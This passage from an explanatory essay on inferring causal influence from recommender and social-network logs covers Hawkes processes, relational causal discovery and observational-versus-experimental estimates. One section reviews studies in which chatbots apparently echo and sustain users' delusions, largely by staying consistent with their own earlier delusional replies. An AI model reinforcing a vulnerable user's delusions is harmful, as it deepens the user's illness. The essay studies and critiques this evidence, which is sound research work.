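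If taste never changes, a longer history nearly solves the problem. With ten weeks of data, the error variance is 1.09 without exposure and 1.05 with it. But if taste drifts, so that each week's value is 0.9 times the last plus a new random term, the error variance is 1.44 without exposure and 1.36 with it, even with an unlimited history. The likelihood-ratio statistic for comparing these two models, which is twice the difference between their log-likelihoods, would be about 550 on 10,000 user-weeks. If exposure added no information, the statistic would rarely exceed about 30, even with twenty weeks of exposures in the model.

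Recommenders are especially likely to pass this test without influencing anyone, because engineers build them to predict what users will want. If a recommender uses information that the analyst lacks, such as a user's location, its choices will help forecast the user's behaviour even if they don't affect it.

An unrecorded event can have the same result. When the football club signs its famous player, the app might fill fans' feeds with clips that afternoon, while most fans don't search until the next day. The clips then predict searches that the fans' own histories could not. *Time, Frequency & Time-Varying Causality Measures in Neuroscience* (2017) notes that two processes driven by a third can pass Granger's test even if manipulating one would not change the other.

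### Hawkes processes

Weekly totals discard the order of events within each week. A Hawkes process, which the statistician Alan Hawkes introduced in 1971, keeps the exact times. It models the rate of each type of event as

λᵢ(t) = μᵢ + Σⱼ ∫₀ᵗ φᵢⱼ(t − s) dNⱼ(s)

*Causal Structure Learning in Hawkes Processes with Complex Latent Confounder Networks* (Jin and Huang, 2025) uses this form. λᵢ(t) is the rate of events of type i, say recipe searches, at time t, given everything that happened before. The background rate μᵢ is what λᵢ(t) would be if no earlier event had any effect. φᵢⱼ(u) is how much an event of type j adds to the rate of type i events a time u after it occurs. The integral adds up these contributions over all past events of type j, and the sum runs over all types, including i itself, since one search may lead to another.

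Suppose a user's background rate is 0.1 searches an hour, and each clip adds 0.2e⁻ᵘ to that rate u hours after the user sees it. If the user saw one clip an hour ago and another two hours ago, the current rate is 0.1 + 0.2 × (0.37 + 0.14), or about 0.2 searches an hour. The area under the function is 0.2, so clips directly produce, on average, one search for every five shown. If the function were zero, clips would not Granger-cause searches.

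The basic model has a constant background rate, so it attributes every burst of activity to earlier events. Criminologists face a similar problem with repeat burglaries. One burglary may "boost" the risk of another nearby, or some lasting feature may "flag" the area as attractive to burglars. Reinhart and Greenhouse (2017), in *Self-exciting point processes with spatial covariates*, found in simulations that leaving out such features can inflate the estimated boost. Earlier researchers had shown that simulations with boosting matched real burglaries better than simulations without it. Reinhart and Greenhouse reply that distinguishing two particular models does not mean the two effects can be separated in general.

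One remedy is to let the background rate vary with recorded conditions. Fuchs-Kreiss, Mammen and Polonik (2025) do this for social media users in *Common Drivers in Sparsely Interacting Hawkes Processes*. They look for pairs in which one user is typically active just before the other, but stress that this pattern indicates influence only after controlling for outside events that both users react to. They suggest recording each user's local time, articles in other media and posts by extremely influential users. However, a background rate that can take any shape could overcorrect by explaining all the activity, leaving no influence to find.

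An unrecorded common signal can make events seem to influence one another very strongly. Jung and Lee (2026), in *Common Signals, Spurious Cross-Excitation, and Identification in Multivariate Hawkes Processes*, consider a stream of events that do not affect one another. The stream averages one event a second, but a hidden signal makes the rate vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the variation persists for about ten minutes. A Hawkes process in which each event triggers 0.94 others on average has exactly the same mean and covariances. The arithmetic is the same for an app that gets one search a minute while public interest rises and falls over about ten hours.

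A hidden signal can also make influence seem to run mainly one way when there is none. In another of their examples, two streams respond to the same signal, one about fifteen times faster than the other. Neither stream affects the other, yet in the best linear prediction each event in the fast stream accounts for 0.59 events in the slow one, while each event in the slow stream accounts for only 0.22 in the fast one. An app that reacts to news faster than its users will therefore seem to influence them.

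Jung and Lee examine two sources of extra information. One is the way events cluster in threes, which the mean and covariances don't capture. For two or three streams, this is generally enough to rule out alternatives close to the true values, but not distant ones. Estimates are also poor when the signal is weak. The other source is a proxy, a recorded stream that reflects the same signal but neither affects the streams under study nor responds to them. With a proxy five times as informative about the signal as each stream, the false 0.59 falls to 0.145. A newspaper's daily count of football stories might work as a proxy, provided its editors don't follow what is popular on the app.

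### Delusional conversations with chatbots

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the order of messages to study whether chatbots reinforce users' delusions or only echo them. Nineteen people donated 390,447 messages. The donors were recruited through media contacts and the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them. A language model labelled a message delusional if it seemed to express belief in something impossible or highly implausible, excluding jokes and fiction. It gave this label to 15.3 percent of user messages and 28.6 percent of chatbot messages.

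Their statistical model resembles a Hawkes process that counts turns instead of hours. For a user's message at turn t, it has the form

log-odds of a delusion = α + β_CH z_CH(t) + β_HH z_HH(t)

The intercept α differs between participants. The letters C and H stand for chatbot and human, so z_CH is the accumulated influence of the chatbot's delusional messages on the user, and z_HH that of the user's own. A second equation, with its own intercept, predicts the chatbot's messages from the user's influence (HC) and the chatbot's influence on itself (CC). Each z follows the rule

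z(t) = e^(−λ) × (z(t − 1) + u(t))

where u(t) is the number of delusional messages from the source since the last turn of the speaker being predicted, and λ sets how fast their influence fades. Every z returns to zero when a new conversation starts.

The first effect of a single delusional message is β times e^(−λ). The third column below shows this as a multiplier on the odds that the affected speaker's next message is delusional.

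| Pathway | Average β | Odds multiplier at next turn | Half-life in turns | Average contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 1.7 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 3.5 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.1 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to self | 1.25 | 2.6 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

For a user with average parameters and no earlier delusional messages in the conversation, one delusional message from the chatbot raises the chance that the next user message is delusional from 4.8 to 7.9 percent. Mehta and colleagues conclude that users set off sharp increases in delusion, while chatbots sustain them, mostly by staying consistent with their own earlier replies. As they also report, the chatbot's influence on users lasts longer than users' influence on the chatbot, but both half-lives are shorter than one turn. By the third turn, when the chatbot's influence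 is the larger of the two, it raises the odds of a delusional user message by only about 10 percent.

To test for feedback, they removed the path from chatbot to user and refitted the model. The likelihood-ratio statistic was 2,988.49 on 3 degrees of freedom, one each for the path's average strength, its variation between people and its rate of decay. If the path had no effect, a value above 8 would be unusual. The statistic is so large partly because there were 180,921 user messages. Including the path raises the probability the model assigns to a message's actual label by only about 0.8 percent on average.

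Mehta and colleagues use evidence from the order of events because, they argue, the best test, an experiment that manipulates how a chatbot responds to delusions, would be unethical. Because causes precede effects, they regard dependence over time as necessary but not sufficient for influence, and as stronger evidence than correlations that ignore order. They say that unobserved confounding or a wrong model could mislead them, and that their 19 severe cases do not represent chatbot users in general. They also say that the labels contain errors and describe what people wrote, not what they believed. They did not model what happens when a chatbot refuses or corrects a delusion.

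Confounding seems the most serious of these problems. The separate intercept for each participant allows for lasting differences between people, but neither model allows for changes in a user's state. The drifting-taste example had no influence, yet its likelihood-ratio statistic per observation was more than three times as large as this study's.

Suppose half of a person's conversations take place on bad days, and the chatbot's replies have no effect on the user. On bad days, 30 percent of the user's messages and 50 percent of the chatbot's are delusional. On good days, the figures are 2 and 10 percent. The averages of these rates are close to the study's. After a user message without a delusion, the user's next message is delusional 24 percent of the time if the chatbot's reply was delusional, and 10 percent of the time if it was not. The odds differ by a factor of 2.8, compared with the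 study's 1.7. The chatbot could be responding to hints in the user's messages that fall short of a delusion, which the yes-or-no labels leave out.

The full model uses everything earlier in the conversation, so it would reduce this false effect. But many conversations offer little history. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, a companion study of the same 19 people, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) counted 4,761 conversations with a median length of 14 messages. They also found that conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. A user who was already attached to the chatbot might both declare love and keep talking. Moore and colleagues call for research that can establish what causes what.

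The estimates also can't show how an ordinary user would respond to the same messages, because of how people entered the study. Someone whose illness happened to worsen during months of heavy chatbot use is likely to join such a support group, whether or not the chatbot contributed. People who read similar replies and ignored them had no reason to donate their logs, and the researchers left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions.

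The labels could also have created some of the apparent influence, a possibility that Mehta and colleagues do not discuss. The language model was given the three preceding messages along with each message it labelled. That context helps it interpret a reply such as "yes, exactly", but a delusional chatbot message may make it more likely to label an innocent reply delusional. About a third of the user messages it labelled delusional were not, according to the majority of three human raters.

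Suppose 10 percent of user messages are truly delusional whatever the chatbot has just written, and the language model labels them all correctly. Suppose it also wrongly labels as delusional 4 percent of the other user messages after an ordinary chatbot message and 10 percent after a delusional one. The labelled rates are then 13.6 and 19 percent, so the odds differ by a factor of 1.5 even though the chatbot has no influence. These invented error rates would reproduce both the study's overall rate of delusional user messages and its share of false labels. Nobody has shown that the real errors follow this pattern, but labelling each user message without the chatbot's messages in view would be a simple way to check.

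The ethical objection is strongest for experiments that encourage delusions. A company could instead randomise which users get a new safeguard first. Model updates also change a chatbot's replies for reasons unrelated to any one user. The chatbot's influence on itself is even easier to test, because researchers can edit an earlier reply in a saved conversation and rerun the model without involving anyone. Mehta and colleagues propose replaying real conversations, though their purpose is to evaluate chatbots.

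### Looking for the hidden process

Jin and Huang try to detect hidden common causes from event times. They divide time into short intervals and count the events in each. In a Hawkes process, each count approaches a weighted sum of earlier counts plus noise as the intervals shrink. A hidden process that drives two recorded ones leaves a pattern in the covariances of the counts.

Suppose an unrecorded stream of football news raises both exposures and searches, but exposures twice as much. Given past exposures and searches, any other series that carries information about the news should covary twice as strongly with exposures as with searches. For example, its covariances with them might be 6 and 3 at one time lag and 4 and 2 at another. This proportionality resembles the covariance pattern that Dai and colleagues used to detect a single latent taste.

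The method requires every influence to fade along the same curve, so pairs of processes can differ in the strength of their influence but not in its timing. The hidden process must affect at least two recorded ones, through routes that have no loops and pass through equal numbers of other hidden processes. The log must also contain at least one other process with no direct link to those two. The method also assumes a version of faithfulness, which rules out proportions that arise by coincidence. If a hidden process breaks the conditions on routes, the algorithm is designed to leave it out of the graph.

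The shared curve is a strong assumption for a recommender. Jung and Lee proved that means and covariances cannot in general distinguish a common signal from real influence. Jin and Huang use only covariances, but their result is compatible with that proof because they restrict the possible models, partly by excluding differences in timing. If the app reacts to news within hours and its users react the next day, the restriction fails in the case where influence is most likely to be inferred falsely.

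Jin and Huang used the F1 score to measure the method's accuracy in simulations. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of reported arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found. With 80,000 intervals, the method did well, scoring 0.93 when the log recorded every process, 0.92 with one hidden common cause, and 0.84 when a recorded process also affected the hidden one. With 30,000 intervals, the scores were around 0.7. Tripling the width of the intervals in the 80,000-interval test reduced the scores to between 0.25 and 0.59. Making the hidden routes unequal in length did little harm to accuracy, partly because the simulated influences faded exponentially.

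They also tested it on alarms from a mobile phone network, for which experts had worked out the true causes. They took five types of alarm from one device and removed one type from the data. The method correctly inferred a hidden process behind two of the remaining four and scored 0.76, while the best rival scored 0.49. When they merged the records of all 55 devices and used all 18 types of alarm, its score fell to 0.17, which they attribute to differences between devices. Pooling logs from users with different tastes could cause the same problem, because a lasting taste changes a user's background rates and is not a hidden stream of events.

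In the single-device test, the method missed one arrow, the one between the two alarms that shared the hidden cause. In a recommender log, those two alarms would correspond to exposure and behaviour, and the missing arrow to influence. The test for a hidden cause already accounts for the pasts of both processes, so it gives the same result whether or not one affects the other. It could show that news lies behind both the clips and the searches, but not whether the clips also affected the searches.

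## Causal discovery when users are connected

Most of the methods described so far treat each user as an independent draw from a population. But users copy their friends, have friends like themselves and follow the same fashions. For this reason, an ordinary test reported too many dependences in the earlier example of 100 separate groups. Methods for clustered data can correct that error because the groups are independent of one another. On a social network, the groups are connected and may form a single group, so these methods may not work.

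Suppose an app's users form two halves with almost no ties between them. A craze for baking clips starts with a random user and spreads through that user's half, and a craze for chess puzzles starts with another random user and spreads the same way. If both start in the same half, the same users take up both. If they start in different halves, nobody takes up both. Either way, the two habits are perfectly correlated in the log, although neither craze affected the other and they had no common cause. PC and FCI would keep an edge between the habits. Having more users would not remove the edge, because the log would still record only one run of each craze.

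This is an extreme case of the spurious association that Lee and Ogburn (2019) describe in *Network Dependence Can Lead to Spurious Associations and Invalid Inference*. They distinguish it from confounding because, if we could rerun the app many times, the correlations would average out to zero, whereas a confounder would push them in the same direction each time.

In their simulations, two unrelated variables each followed the same network. An ordinary 95 percent confidence interval for the relation between them should contain zero in 95 percent of runs. It did so in 94.8 percent of runs when the researchers shuffled one variable to break its connection with the network, but in only 71 percent when the dependence on the network was strongest. An ordinary test would therefore have reported a false link in 29 percent of the runs with the strongest dependence.

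Dependence between connected users can arise because people influence their neighbours in the network, or because neighbours share latent traits. Homophily can produce a false link between exposure and behaviour even when no trait affects both. This can happen if exposure depends on musical taste, behaviour depends on health, and friends tend to match on both.

Lee and Ogburn found signs of network dependence in the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed residents of one Massachusetts town since 1948 and supplied the data for Christakis and Fowler's work on obesity. They refitted a simplified version of one of the obesity models for siblings and found that the variation in obesity that the model didn't explain was correlated across the network. This is a reason to doubt the model's margins of error, though it doesn't show that obesity fails to spread between people.

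In the simulations, a model given the exact correlation between each pair of people removed most of the false links. Slightly wrong correlations brought errors back, and nobody knows the exact values for a real network. Matching similar people doesn't easily solve the problem either, because similar people are often close in the network. In *Network-Constrained Matching and Randomization-Based Inference for Causal Effects*, Dong and Lee (2026) simulated 300 people and a treatment with no effect. Under strong dependence, an ordinary regression found an effect 24.2 percent of the time instead of the intended 5 percent. Matching only on recorded characteristics reduced this to about 19 percent. Also keeping matched people at least three steps apart in the network did no better by itself. The rate fell to 5.8 percent only when the test also used the true pattern of dependence.

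### Users, posts and reactions

Relational causal models include the connections in the graph. *Relational Causal Discovery with Latent Confounders* (Piras, Negro and colleagues, 2025) uses an example in which users and posts are linked by reactions. All three have attributes, such as a user's sentiment, a post's engagement and the frequency of a reaction. A relational variable combines an attribute with a route to it. For example, [User, Reacts, Post].Engagement is the engagement of every post that a given user reacts to. A single arrow can then represent a general rule, such as "the sentiment of the users who react to a post affects its engagement".

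Applying the rule requires the actual network of links, called the skeleton. If Anna and Bob both react to a recipe, the rule becomes two arrows, one from each person's sentiment to the recipe's engagement. Doing this for every rule gives a ground graph, an ordinary causal graph with a node for each attribute of each user, post and reaction.

The general rules can suggest an independence that fails in the actual network of users and posts. *Relational Causal Models with Cycles* (Ahsan, Arbour and Zheleva, 2022) gives an example in which a media company adjusts its stance to the engagement its posts receive. Under the rules, users' sentiment affects engagement, which affects the company's stance, so a user's sentiment seems to be independent of the stance given the engagement of the posts that user reacts to. Suppose Bob reacts to one of the company's posts, and Alice reacts to that post and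 another. The first post's engagement is a collider because both users' sentiments affect it, so conditioning on it makes Bob's sentiment depend on Alice's. Alice's sentiment also affects the second post's engagement and therefore the company's stance, so Bob's sentiment and the stance are still dependent.

An abstract ground graph prevents this mistake by summarising the connections that could occur in any network with the same kinds of entities and links. Each graph is built from a single perspective, such as the user's or the post's, and covers routes up to a chosen length. In this example, the graph shows that the analyst must also condition on the sentiment of the other users who reacted to Bob's post.

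### Finding the direction across a link

Maier, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2013) used these graphs to extend PC to connected data in *A Sound and Complete Algorithm for Learning Causal Models from Relational Data*. Their algorithm, relational causal discovery (RCD), can find the direction of an arrow between two attributes without a third attribute.

Suppose exactly two users react to each post, and nobody reacts to more than one post. In the first case, sentiment affects engagement. The two users' sentiments are independent with variance 1, and engagement is their sum plus noise of variance 1. In the second case, engagement affects sentiment. Engagement has variance 1, and each user's sentiment equals engagement plus separate noise of variance 1. Sentiment and engagement are correlated in both cases, so PC could not determine which affects the other from a table with one row per reaction.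 RCD also compares the two users' sentiments with each other, which are independent in the first case and correlated in the second.

| | Sentiment affects engagement | Engagement affects sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance of the two users' sentiments | 0 | 1 |
| The same, given engagement | −0.33 | 0 |

Engagement is a collider in the first world and the middle of a fork in the second, which is enough to tell the two worlds apart. In simulations where RCD was given perfect answers about independence, every arrow it directed was correct. PC, given the same answers but run on a single flattened table, added false links and missed real ones.

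However, RCD assumes causal sufficiency, meaning that the variables have no unmeasured common causes. In an example from Piras and colleagues, the frequency of reactions is unmeasured and affects both user activity and post engagement. RCD then misses two real arrows between recorded user attributes.

### RelFCI and latent causes

Piras and colleagues' RelFCI algorithm combines RCD with FCI to allow for latent confounders. The analyst supplies the kinds of entities, the links between them, and the maximum number of steps, h, that a direct effect can travel along those links.

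RelFCI begins by listing every possible dependence up to 2h steps long, because a latent attribute could affect two recorded attributes that are each h steps away in opposite directions. It then builds a graph for each perspective and, like FCI, removes edges and marks colliders. Finally, it applies RCD's orientation rules and seven from FCI until nothing changes. Whenever a rule determines the mark at one end of an edge, RelFCI copies that mark to all the edges that represent the same dependence, including those in other perspectives.

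The main theorem is that, with perfect independence tests and a large enough step limit, the output is correct and determines every mark that can be determined from the independences. The proof assumes faithfulness, no causal loops, no selection, and no effects of latent variables on one another. Only attributes can be latent, so the log must contain every relevant user, post and link.

Piras and colleagues tested RelFCI on 22,000 synthetic models with one or two latent attributes. It consistently found more of the true edges than RCD and reported fewer false ones. But they took the answer to every independence test from the true graph instead of estimating it from data. This checks the logic of the search, but not how well RelFCI would work on a real log, which is a finite sample from one network with dependent observations.

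In *Towards Robust Relational Causal Discovery*, Lee and Honavar (2020) ran a relative of RCD on data from 300 simulated models, using statistical tests instead of perfect answers about which variables are independent. About 98 to 99 percent of the links the algorithm found were real, but it missed between 20 and 42 percent of the true ones.

The directions of the links were harder to find. Even when the researchers supplied the correct links and about 500 entities of each kind, the simplest version of RCD's comparison identified the direction correctly only 54 percent of the time. It compares each user with everyone who shares any post with them, and most of those people are irrelevant to any one post. Comparing users one post at a time and screening out weak dependences raised the accuracy to 77 percent.

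These simulations had no latent causes, which makes testing easier. Lee and Honavar explain that once an analyst conditions on everything that directly affects a user's behaviour, only independent noise remains, so an ordinary test works. RelFCI is for cases where some of those causes are unobserved. If friends share an unobserved cause, their behaviour is still correlated after conditioning, and the ordinary test can fail again.

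### When taste creates the links

Piras and colleagues say latent confounders are key to separating homophily from contagion. RelFCI can represent a latent taste that affects two recorded attributes. In Shalizi and Thomas's proof, though, Ian and Joey have separate tastes, which are correlated in the data because the study selects pairs of friends. RelFCI takes the links as given and assumes no selection, so it does not model how this correlation arises.

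The same problem arises with exposure if a link means that the app showed a post to a user. Suppose half of users like cooking and half like football, half of all posts are about each, and the app takes 80 percent of each user's posts from their favourite topic. Taste and topic are then strongly correlated among linked users and posts because the ranker matched them. The posts did not change the users' tastes, the users did not change the posts' topics, and nothing caused both. If we assume there is no selection, an edge between taste and topic can only mean an effect or a latent common cause, and both would be wrong.

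RCD may have made this mistake on real data. Maier and colleagues ran it on 1,733 films from the recommender MovieLens, with about 75,000 user ratings and details of the casts and directors. RCD inferred that the number of films a movie's actors have appeared in affects the number its director has directed. Maier and colleagues suggest that established actors may tend to work with experienced directors. If so, the result reflects who works with whom, and giving an actor more roles would not lead a director to make more films.

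Homophily can also make RCD infer the wrong direction. Suppose sentiment affects engagement, and the two users who react to a post tend to feel alike, with a correlation of 0.62. Their sentiments are then independent given engagement, as they would be if engagement affected sentiment, so RCD would reverse the arrow. Exact independence would be a coincidence, but with data on 200 posts, a test would miss the remaining dependence about half the time or more at any correlation from 0.5 to 0.7.

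An analyst could instead link every user to every post and record whether the post was shown as an attribute of the link. The graph could then include an arrow from taste to exposure. But 10,000 users and 10,000 posts would produce 100 million links, and any taste that the logs don't record would still confound exposure and behaviour. Maier and colleagues left the causes of links to future work.

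### Comparing items that share an owner

An older technique controls for some latent causes without modelling them. *Relational Blocking for Causal Discovery* (Rattigan, Maier and Jensen, 2011) compares only items linked to the same entity, which holds everything about that entity constant, whether recorded or not. Twin studies hold family background constant in the same way.

On the programming site Stack Overflow, questions with higher scores also get more views. Across all questions from March 2010, the squared correlation between the two was 0.51, but among questions by the same user it was 0.12. Rattigan and colleagues conclude that qualities of the person asking, such as expertise or writing style, explain most of the relationship. Comparing within groups in this way, which is called blocking, greatly weakened 16 of the 20 noticeable associations they found between pairs of attributes.

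Blocking also avoids a risk of ordinary adjustment. If an author's reputation depends on both the scores and the views of their questions, adjusting for reputation conditions on a collider. Grouping questions by author does not, because scores and views don't affect who wrote a question.

The technique requires links from one entity to many items, which a recommender log provides because each exposure belongs to one user. Comparing a user's exposures with each other removes the effect of general habits, such as clicking on nearly everything, but not of a preference for particular items, so personalisation still confounds the comparison. For example, if a cooking fan's feed puts cooking clips at the top and football clips at the bottom, the fan will click more at the top even if position has no effect.

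### Feedback between users

RCD and RelFCI both exclude causal loops, including any arrow from one person's attribute to the same attribute in another person. They therefore cannot represent the simplest form of contagion, in which one user's sentiment affects a friend's. An analyst with dated records could get around this by treating last week's sentiment and this week's as different attributes.

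Ahsan and colleagues allow loops in the model itself. In their example, users' sentiment affects a post's engagement, which in turn affects their sentiment. They prove which independences such a model implies in every possible network, assuming no latent confounders and at least two links per entity. Loops leave fewer independences for a discovery method to use, because conditioning on a variable in the middle of a chain no longer blocks the chain if the next variable belongs to the same loop.

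The proof by Piras and colleagues concerns what a known graph implies, not how to learn one. They cite a 2023 algorithm from the same group for learning relational models with loops, but leave loops and selection in models with latent variables to future work. Causal discovery from a recommender's logs would need a method that handles all three if the recommender retrains on users' clicks (a loop), users' tastes are unrecorded (latent variables), and some users close their accounts (selection).

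## Adjusting for the ranker's inputs and users' past behaviour

Shalizi and Thomas described two ways to separate influence from homophily in studies of friends, and both have counterparts for recommender logs. An analyst can try to record everything the system used to choose what to show, or try to measure the traits that make users behave as they do.

### Recording what the ranker used

Suppose a ranker uses a score S, a rough estimate of the user's taste, and sets exposure to X = S + Z, where Z is random variation unrelated to taste. Among users with the same score, exposure differs only because of Z. Regressing behaviour on both X and S therefore gives the right effect, which is 0 in the similarity world and 0.5 in the influence world. This works even if S is a poor measure of taste, because taste affects exposure only through S.

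To adjust for the ranker's inputs, a platform could log the probability with which the ranker chose each recommendation, instead of keeping thousands of inputs. Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin proved in 1983 that if adjusting for a set of inputs removes confounding, so does comparing people with the same probability of exposure given those inputs.

This number is useless if the ranker always shows the item with the highest score, because every probability is then 0 or 1 and there is no overlap. Adding randomness restores overlap, but adding only a little gives imprecise estimates, as it did with the weak exploration flag.

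Users also affect their own exposure. Suppose an app shows a shoe advert to everyone who opens it during a certain week. The advert has no effect, but 4 percent of those who open the app buy shoes online that week, compared with 1 percent of the rest. The advert therefore seems to quadruple the purchase rate, and adjusting for the ranker's inputs doesn't correct this because the ranker treats everyone alike. Similarly, someone who searches for "running shoes" sees shoes because they already want some, but comparing only people who typed the same words may leave nobody who saw anything else.

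Comparing occasions instead of people can adjust for users' visits. This requires a record of every time the system could have shown the advert, including the times it showed something else. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) explains why advertising platforms rarely keep such a record. Facebook auctions each advertising slot, and the paper estimates that Facebook runs billions of auctions a day, each with hundreds of relevant data points.

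They also argue that overlap can hold even when the auction's rule is fixed, because a user might be hiking out of range of the internet, the advertiser might have used up its daily budget, or the user might stop scrolling before reaching the advert. The budget is a fairly good source of variation, because when it runs out depends mostly on which other people visited Facebook earlier that day. The other two are less helpful. A hiker without a signal sees fewer adverts and also buys less online that week, so the lost signal restores overlap but also introduces confounding. Gordon and colleagues say that people who visit Facebook more are generally more active online and more likely to do what advertisers want.

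### How engineering practices bring confounding back

Even when the platform has all the inputs, the people who train its models may leave some out. Merkov and colleagues describe a team that adds an input to its ranker and later removes it. They simulated this with two inputs that could each take five values, ten possible recommendations and 400,000 samples.

As a smaller example, suppose an app recommends either a football clip or a cooking clip. Football fans make up 30 percent of users, and they click on 20 percent of football clips and 4 percent of cooking clips. Everyone else clicks on 2 percent of football clips and 10 percent of cooking clips. Showing football to everyone would give a click rate of 7.4 percent, and showing cooking to everyone would give 8.2 percent. On day 0 the app chooses at random. Each night the team estimates click rates from that day's log, and the next day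 the app shows whichever clip has the higher estimate, except for 10 percent of recommendations, which it still picks at random. The team can identify fans from their viewing history, but the ranker uses this information only on day 2.

| Day | Ranker uses viewing history | Estimated click rates from the day before | Clip shown to most users | Actual click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | None | Random | 7.8% |
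| 1 | No | Football 7.4%, cooking 8.2% | Cooking | 8.2% |
| 2 | Yes | Separate rates for fans and others | Football to fans, cooking to others | 12.5% |
| 3 | No | Football 18.0%, cooking 9.9% | Football | 7.4% |
| 4 | No | Football 7.4%, cooking 8.2% | Cooking | 8.2% |

The team follows the same procedure for day 3 as for day 1, but the result is worse than choosing at random. On day 2 the app showed football mostly to fans, so football clips got many clicks, and a model without viewing history predicts high click rates for football regardless of who is watching. An outside analyst with the same log would make the same mistake and conclude that showing football instead of cooking raises the click rate by 8 points, when it lowers it by 0.8 points for the average user.

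In this example the problem lasts a day, but an A/B test can prolong it. Suppose half of users get the ranker that uses viewing history, half get the one that doesn't, and both rankers train on the combined log. The simpler ranker then learns from clicks that the other one's targeting produced. With the numbers above, it shows football to nearly everyone for as long as the test runs, and its click rate is 7.4 percent instead of 8.2. Although the test is properly randomised, it overstates the benefit of viewing history as about 5 percentage points instead of 4.3. Merkov and colleagues recommend training each ranker only on its own log, which solves the problem but leaves each with less data.

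Dividing the work between teams has a similar result. A shop might multiply one team's estimate of the chance of a click by another team's estimate of the chance that a click leads to a sale. If only the sales model uses income, income still affects what the shop recommends. An analyst would therefore need the inputs of both models, and of every ranker that ran during the period, along with a record of which ranker served which user. Merkov and colleagues acknowledge that companies don't publish such details, and describe their view that these practices are widespread as informed speculation.

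### Matching people with similar histories

The other approach is to measure what drives behaviour. Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009), in *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks*, studied how a mobile app spread among 27.4 million users of an instant messaging network. They matched users whose friends had adopted the app with users who were equally likely to have such friends but had none. They based the match on 46 characteristics, including demographics, location and past online behaviour, and treated any remaining difference in adoption as influence. They found that earlier methods overstated influence by 300 to 700 percent, and that homophily explained more than half of the apparent contagion.

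Matching on forty-six characteristics may still omit a relevant one, such as a liking for new gadgets. If friends share that liking, the matched estimate is still too high. *Evidence for complex contagion models of social contagion from observational data* describes the study as an attempt to find an upper bound on influence. Reading the estimate as an upper bound assumes that friends had not already influenced any of the behaviour used for matching. If they had, matching removes real influence as well as similarity.

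*Multidimensional diffusion processes in dynamic online networks* (Easley, Patacchini and colleagues, 2020) matched people on preferences that a machine learning algorithm had inferred from their earlier adoption decisions. This lowered the estimate of peer influence significantly more than matching on the earlier decisions themselves or on other observable characteristics. Matching on observable characteristics had probably left much of the similarity between peers unaccounted for, but without an experiment it is hard to say which estimate was closest to the truth.

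### The Facebook comparison

*Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* (Eckles and Bakshy, 2017) used such an experiment. When a Facebook user shares a link, a story about it can appear in friends' News Feeds. Facebook withheld these stories for a small random selection of user-link pairs. Users who saw that a friend had shared a link shared it themselves 0.130 percent of the time. Users who would have seen this if Facebook had not withheld the story shared the link 0.019 percent of the time. Exposure therefore made sharing 6.8 times as likely. The experiment produced 220 million observations.

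Eckles and Bakshy then replaced the random control group with 677 million ordinary observations in which a user had not seen a friend share the link. This is the comparison an analyst without an experiment would have to make. For each website, they built a model to predict how likely a user was to see a friend share one of its links. They grouped users by this probability and found how often the unexposed users in each group shared the link. They averaged these rates, weighting each group by its number of exposed users. The accuracy of the result depended greatly on the model's inputs.

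| What the model adjusted for | How many times as likely exposure seemed to make sharing | Bias removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.5 | 0% |
| Age and gender | 22.5 | 28% |
| Those and general activity on Facebook | 20.0 | 39% |
| The same, plus past sharing from 3,703 other websites | 11.6 | 78% |
| The same general measures, plus past sharing from the link's own website | 8.8 | 91% |
| All of these | 7.4 | 97% |
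| The experiment | 6.8 | |

Without adjustment, the estimate was 320 percent too high. Adjusting for one variable, the number of links a user had shared from the same website in the previous six months, reduced the error more than adjusting for thousands of others. The full model's estimate did not differ significantly from the experimental one.

The size of the original error depends on how it is measured. The unadjusted estimate was 0.126 percentage points of extra sharing per exposure, only 13 percent above the true 0.111. But the overestimate could not have been much larger on this scale, because hardly anyone shared a link without seeing it first. Even attributing every share to the friend's example would have given an estimate of 0.130.

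These results are consistent with Shalizi and Thomas's proof that observing friends cannot determine influence unless the analyst adds assumptions. Eckles and Bakshy assumed that past sharing captures nearly everything that makes both exposure and sharing more likely, and the experiment showed that this was close to true for these links. The 677 million observations alone could not have shown this, because the log would have looked the same if an unrecorded interest had accounted for part of the remaining 7.4.

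The assumption also failed for some of the links. Eckles and Bakshy divided the websites into fifths by how popular they were before the study. For the least popular fifth, every model was about equally biased, because almost nobody had shared anything from those sites, so the most useful variable was zero for nearly everyone. This doesn't show in the overall figure because the most popular tenth of sites accounted for more than 58 percent of exposures. Eckles and Bakshy warn against relying on such adjustment for rare or new behaviours, which researchers often want to study as they start to spread. They also doubt that the result carries over to outcomes like obesity, which develop slowly through many different habits.

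### Six hundred advertising experiments

A later comparison on the same platform went much worse. Gordon and colleagues analysed 663 advertising experiments that began on Facebook in the United States between November 2019 and March 2020. Each experiment had a control group that never saw the advert and a test group that could see it. In the median experiment, 77 percent of the test group saw the advert. The rest did not visit Facebook, scrolled too little or saw a rival's advert instead. Gordon and colleagues ignored the control group and tried to recover the advert's effect by comparing users in the test group who saw it with those who did not.

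They adjusted for over 5,000 features, including each user's interests, up to a month of past purchases or page views on the advertiser's site, and Facebook's estimate of how likely the user was to respond, which is a major factor in who wins the auction. One method grouped users by their estimated probability of exposure, as Eckles and Bakshy had done. The other, double machine learning, also predicted how each user would behave and combined the two predictions. The table gives the median lift, the percentage by which the advert raised the rate of an action among people who saw it.

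| Action | Experiment | Grouping by probability | Double machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 173% | 83% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 176% | 58% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 64% | 24% |

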